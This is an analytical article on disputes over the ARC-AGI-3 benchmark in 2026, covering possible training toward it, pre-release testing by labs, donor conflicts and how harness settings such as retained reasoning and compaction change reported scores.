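A model can score higher after practising on similar tasks, even if no hidden tasks have leaked. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code without being prompted to, but this is not evidence of a leak, because a model can learn the code from the public puzzles.

A sharper dispute followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, almost four times the previous record of 7.78%. It also completed five public games that no model had beaten. The foundation credited stronger logical reasoning, because it had observed Opus 5 translating games into algebraic notation and writing its own equations for reflections.

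The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised another possibility. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 came out, so it could have trained the model for that kind of game. Annotators could have marked useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, could have strengthened exploration and planning. Anthropic has not explained the gain. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the end of the model's training knowledge at May 2026, two months after the benchmark's launch, which means Anthropic had the opportunity to train for it but doesn't show that it did.

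Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, tested the idea on games that Anthropic was unlikely to have prepared for. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, though Witness cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

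Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. The conventional game has familiar mechanics, so it may not test novelty, and the poor result on the unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall.

Kamradt is right that two games are too few to settle the matter. Ning's better evidence is the difference between the overall gains, but the ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula may exaggerate that difference. The formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that goes from four times the human number of actions to twice the human number raises its score for a level from 6.25% to 25%. Opus 5's score also rose about fourfold. Opus 5 finished more games too, so efficiency probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The two gains are not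 directly comparable unless Witness rewards efficiency in the same way.

Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3. Ning compared this to coding, where models first mastered narrow tests such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and training on a widening range of tasks eventually led to today's coding agents. On this view, training aimed at ARC-AGI-3 can raise the score ahead of general ability and still be a step toward it.

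Kamradt said that judging how broad the gain was would require detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games could provide those results, but outsiders see only total scores, so they cannot tell whether Opus 5 gained mainly on the games with familiar mechanics.

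## Testing with the labs before release, and the dispute over test settings

The foundation published Claude Opus 5's scores on 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic released the model, so it must have had access before the public did. It also published GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day in September.

An early test lets a lab launch a model with a score that somebody else measured. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the ARC-AGI-3 result near the top. In it, Greg Kamradt calls Astra the best model the foundation has ever tested. The foundation gains both time to study the model and publicity. Its fundraising page on Every.org, *ARC Prize Foundation*, says the benchmark was relatively obscure before the foundation tested OpenAI's o3, and known to "nearly everyone in tech" afterwards.

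Both sides therefore benefit from a high score on launch day, and the testing policy has rules to limit what a lab can do with early access. ARC Prize tells labs that its tests are not a development tool and that labs "should not expect continuous optimization cycles" based on its feedback. A lab that could repeatedly test and adjust a model would gradually fit it to the hidden tasks, even if the lab never saw them. But the policy doesn't limit the number of tests or promise to publish how many a model had before release.

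Sponsors cannot delay a result. The foundation publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release, and for a model that is already public within 30 days of the end of the test. The policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so a lab could get a poor score for a prototype and drop it without the score becoming public.

The lab also decides how early the foundation gets access. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at High reasoning effort "due to the short testing window", though it also tested the model at Max effort on the two puzzle benchmarks. Opus 5 may therefore be able to score higher than 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, Max effort added about two points.

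### The o3 preview

The best-known early test, in December 2024, was of a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the model scored 75.7% on the 100 Semi-Private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with six samples (separate tries) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. The foundation presented the results at a launch event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

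OpenAI chose the two levels of computing power. It had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, or about 300 of the 400. The rules allowed this because those puzzles exist for practice. The foundation disclosed the training in the first line of its report, but it had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed to the score.

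OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version the foundation had tested, so customers could not buy the system behind the December score. When the foundation tested the released model, it scored about 53% at medium effort. Some of the gap may come from different amounts of computing power, so the two scores don't show that OpenAI made the model worse. The current policy still doesn't require a lab to release the version that the foundation tested, or the foundation to test again after release, so a pre-release score may not apply to the model on sale.

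### Donations, conflicts of interest and the academic panel

Some of the labs that want good scores also donate to the foundation. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs to support ARC-AGI-3. The labs appear to be Google, xAI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Ndea, the five AI companies listed among the supporters on ARC Prize's home page that month. Ndea is Chollet and Knoop's company.

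The amounts differ greatly. In March 2026, ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed $100,000 from Google, $25,000 from Nous Research and $10,000 from Prime Intellect. In August 2026, AI Engineer's profile *ARC Prize Foundation* listed $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from xAI.

The foundation promises in its testing policy that sponsors get no special influence over the development of the benchmarks. On its March donor page, it said "select donors" could join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for the next benchmark, and large donors might be invited to join the board or take an advisory role. These offers are hard to reconcile with the promise, though the foundation may have dropped them since, or it may see general advice as different from special influence.

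There is no sign that donations lead to higher scores. The foundation's results page lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3, far behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was among the five apparent donors. Favouritism would be harder to spot in smaller decisions, such as which model to test first or how much time to spend getting a provider's settings right.

Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a lab whose models the foundation tests, and they must stay out of decisions about that lab. The rule may not cover Ndea, because the recent results include no Ndea model. Still, anyone with a stake in Ndea has an interest in how rival labs perform. On the March page, two of the three board members, Chollet and Knoop, were affiliated with Ndea.

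The foundation also has an independent academic panel. It named four professors to the panel in November 2025 and said they would audit its testing methods. The November 2026 policy names three: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They review the policy and the general approach but not every result, so they may never see a mistake in one model's test.

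Outsiders can look for such mistakes, at least on the public tasks, because the foundation publishes its testing code and, for ARC-AGI-3, posts replays that show every move a model made. The most serious challenge to its scores so far came from OpenAI, which had studied its own model's games.

### What a model remembers between moves

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it gave every model the same instructions and no custom harness, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

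Identical instructions affected models differently. GPT and Gemini models wrote no notes for themselves until ARC Prize reworded the prompt in June to state explicitly that notes would carry forward. The six models it did not re-test had all scored below the new record of 1.5% set that day, so their scores matter little for today's rankings. But those scores are a poor baseline for measuring how much GPT and Gemini models improved that spring.

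The new prompt did not solve the problem for OpenAI. In July tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed these low scores largely to two features of the foundation's harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's models write this reasoning before they reply, and the user doesn't see it. In the sample game where clicking a block removes it, a model might work out privately on its fifth move that the goal is to clear the board. On the sixth, it could see its earlier moves and any short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. If the model hadn't written the goal down in a reply, it would have to work it out again.

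The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit left room for about 42 boards. A game can take hundreds of moves, so a model deep into one no longer had the start of the game in its context.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning from move to move and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which swaps the older part of a long conversation for a summary. A summary might record that clicking removes blocks and that the level ends when none remain, but omit the dozens of boards that led to this conclusion. With both changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

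### Two views of a fair test

OpenAI argued that no test measures a model by itself, because the settings always affect the result. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and it keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning, in OpenAI's view, tests a weakened version of the model that few customers would use.

The foundation first replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet then ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every API customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if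 the foundation clearly reports the settings and the cost.

The foundation originally banned custom harnesses to keep engineers from solving part of the test for the model. Chollet's distinction fits that purpose, because a summarising feature that OpenAI built for long coding sessions doesn't solve any part of the test.

The foundation's policy also gives OpenAI some support. It aims for the same testing procedure for people and machines, and a person playing one of the games remembers why they made their last move. But the comparison with people doesn't entirely favour OpenAI, because even in the plain harness a model can reread an exact record of the last 40 boards, and a person can't.

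The plain harness is still useful. If each provider uses its own memory system, a difference in scores may come from that system rather than the model, and outsiders can't inspect the private reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write. That is reasonable to measure, but it tests note-taking as well as the ability to work out unfamiliar games.

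### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September the foundation decided to report both kinds of result. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for GPT-6 Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. Its twelve runs of Astra on the hidden games gave these scores:

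| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort level did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. When it solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) with the adapter and finished almost four times as fast.

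In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with no reasoning than at low effort, which fits OpenAI's complaint. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort does some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness discards. Each figure comes from a single run, so this explanation is only a guess.

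The bottom row also suggests that compaction matters a lot. A model that does no private reasoning has none to retain, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The foundation's post includes no run that changed only one of the two settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Reading 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used a harness with two changed settings; the other two models had not. The Next Web pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

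To compare the two OpenAI models, a reader needs figures from the same harness and the same set of games.

| | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden games, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Hidden games, provider's memory features | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 99.9% |
| Public games, Standard harness | 13.3% | Not compared here |
| Public games, provider's memory features | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | Not compared here |

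The first row is the more reliable comparison because the foundation measured both figures in the same way. Astra leads by 55 points there, which is still a large margin. The second row is less certain. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quoted the estimate of about 30% from OpenAI's launch scorecard, but a copy of the post from a few days later doesn't include it.

How much of the 92-point difference between 7.8% and 99.9% comes from the model and how much from the harness depends on which changes first. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and the adapter then adds 37. If Sol gets the memory features first, they add about 22 points by OpenAI's estimate, and switching to Astra then adds about 70. Neither split is more correct because the model and the harness affect each other, since a stronger model may make better use of its memory.

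Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% don't show which model is better. OpenAI measured Sol's score on public games with its own settings, while the foundation measured Opus 5's on hidden games with the plain harness. The Decoder's article nevertheless compared the two scores and described Sol as ahead.

### The newest models and the missing labels

By November the leading models were scoring close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter harness, so the Standard harness had become more informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the Standard scores in two posts that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the Provider Adapter.

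| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Score in the results overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | None published | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | None published | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (harness inferred) | 97.72% |

The order of the top two models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by about nine points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two in the other. Neither lead is decisive, because luck could account for a good part of a nine-point gap in one run on 55 games, and scores near 100% leave little room for models to differ.

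In its policy, the foundation promises to report the two kinds of result separately and to label the harness clearly. It does both in its post on GPT-6 Astra, and the notes to the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard define both harnesses. But the results overview, which lists all the models together, has a single ARC-AGI-3 column without harness labels. For the three newest models in the table above, that column shows only the higher score.

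The overview therefore shows OpenAI's models going from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, without indicating that the test conditions changed in between. Readers also can't tell from the overview alone which harness was used for other entries, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% or Gemini 3.8 Flash's 35.00%.
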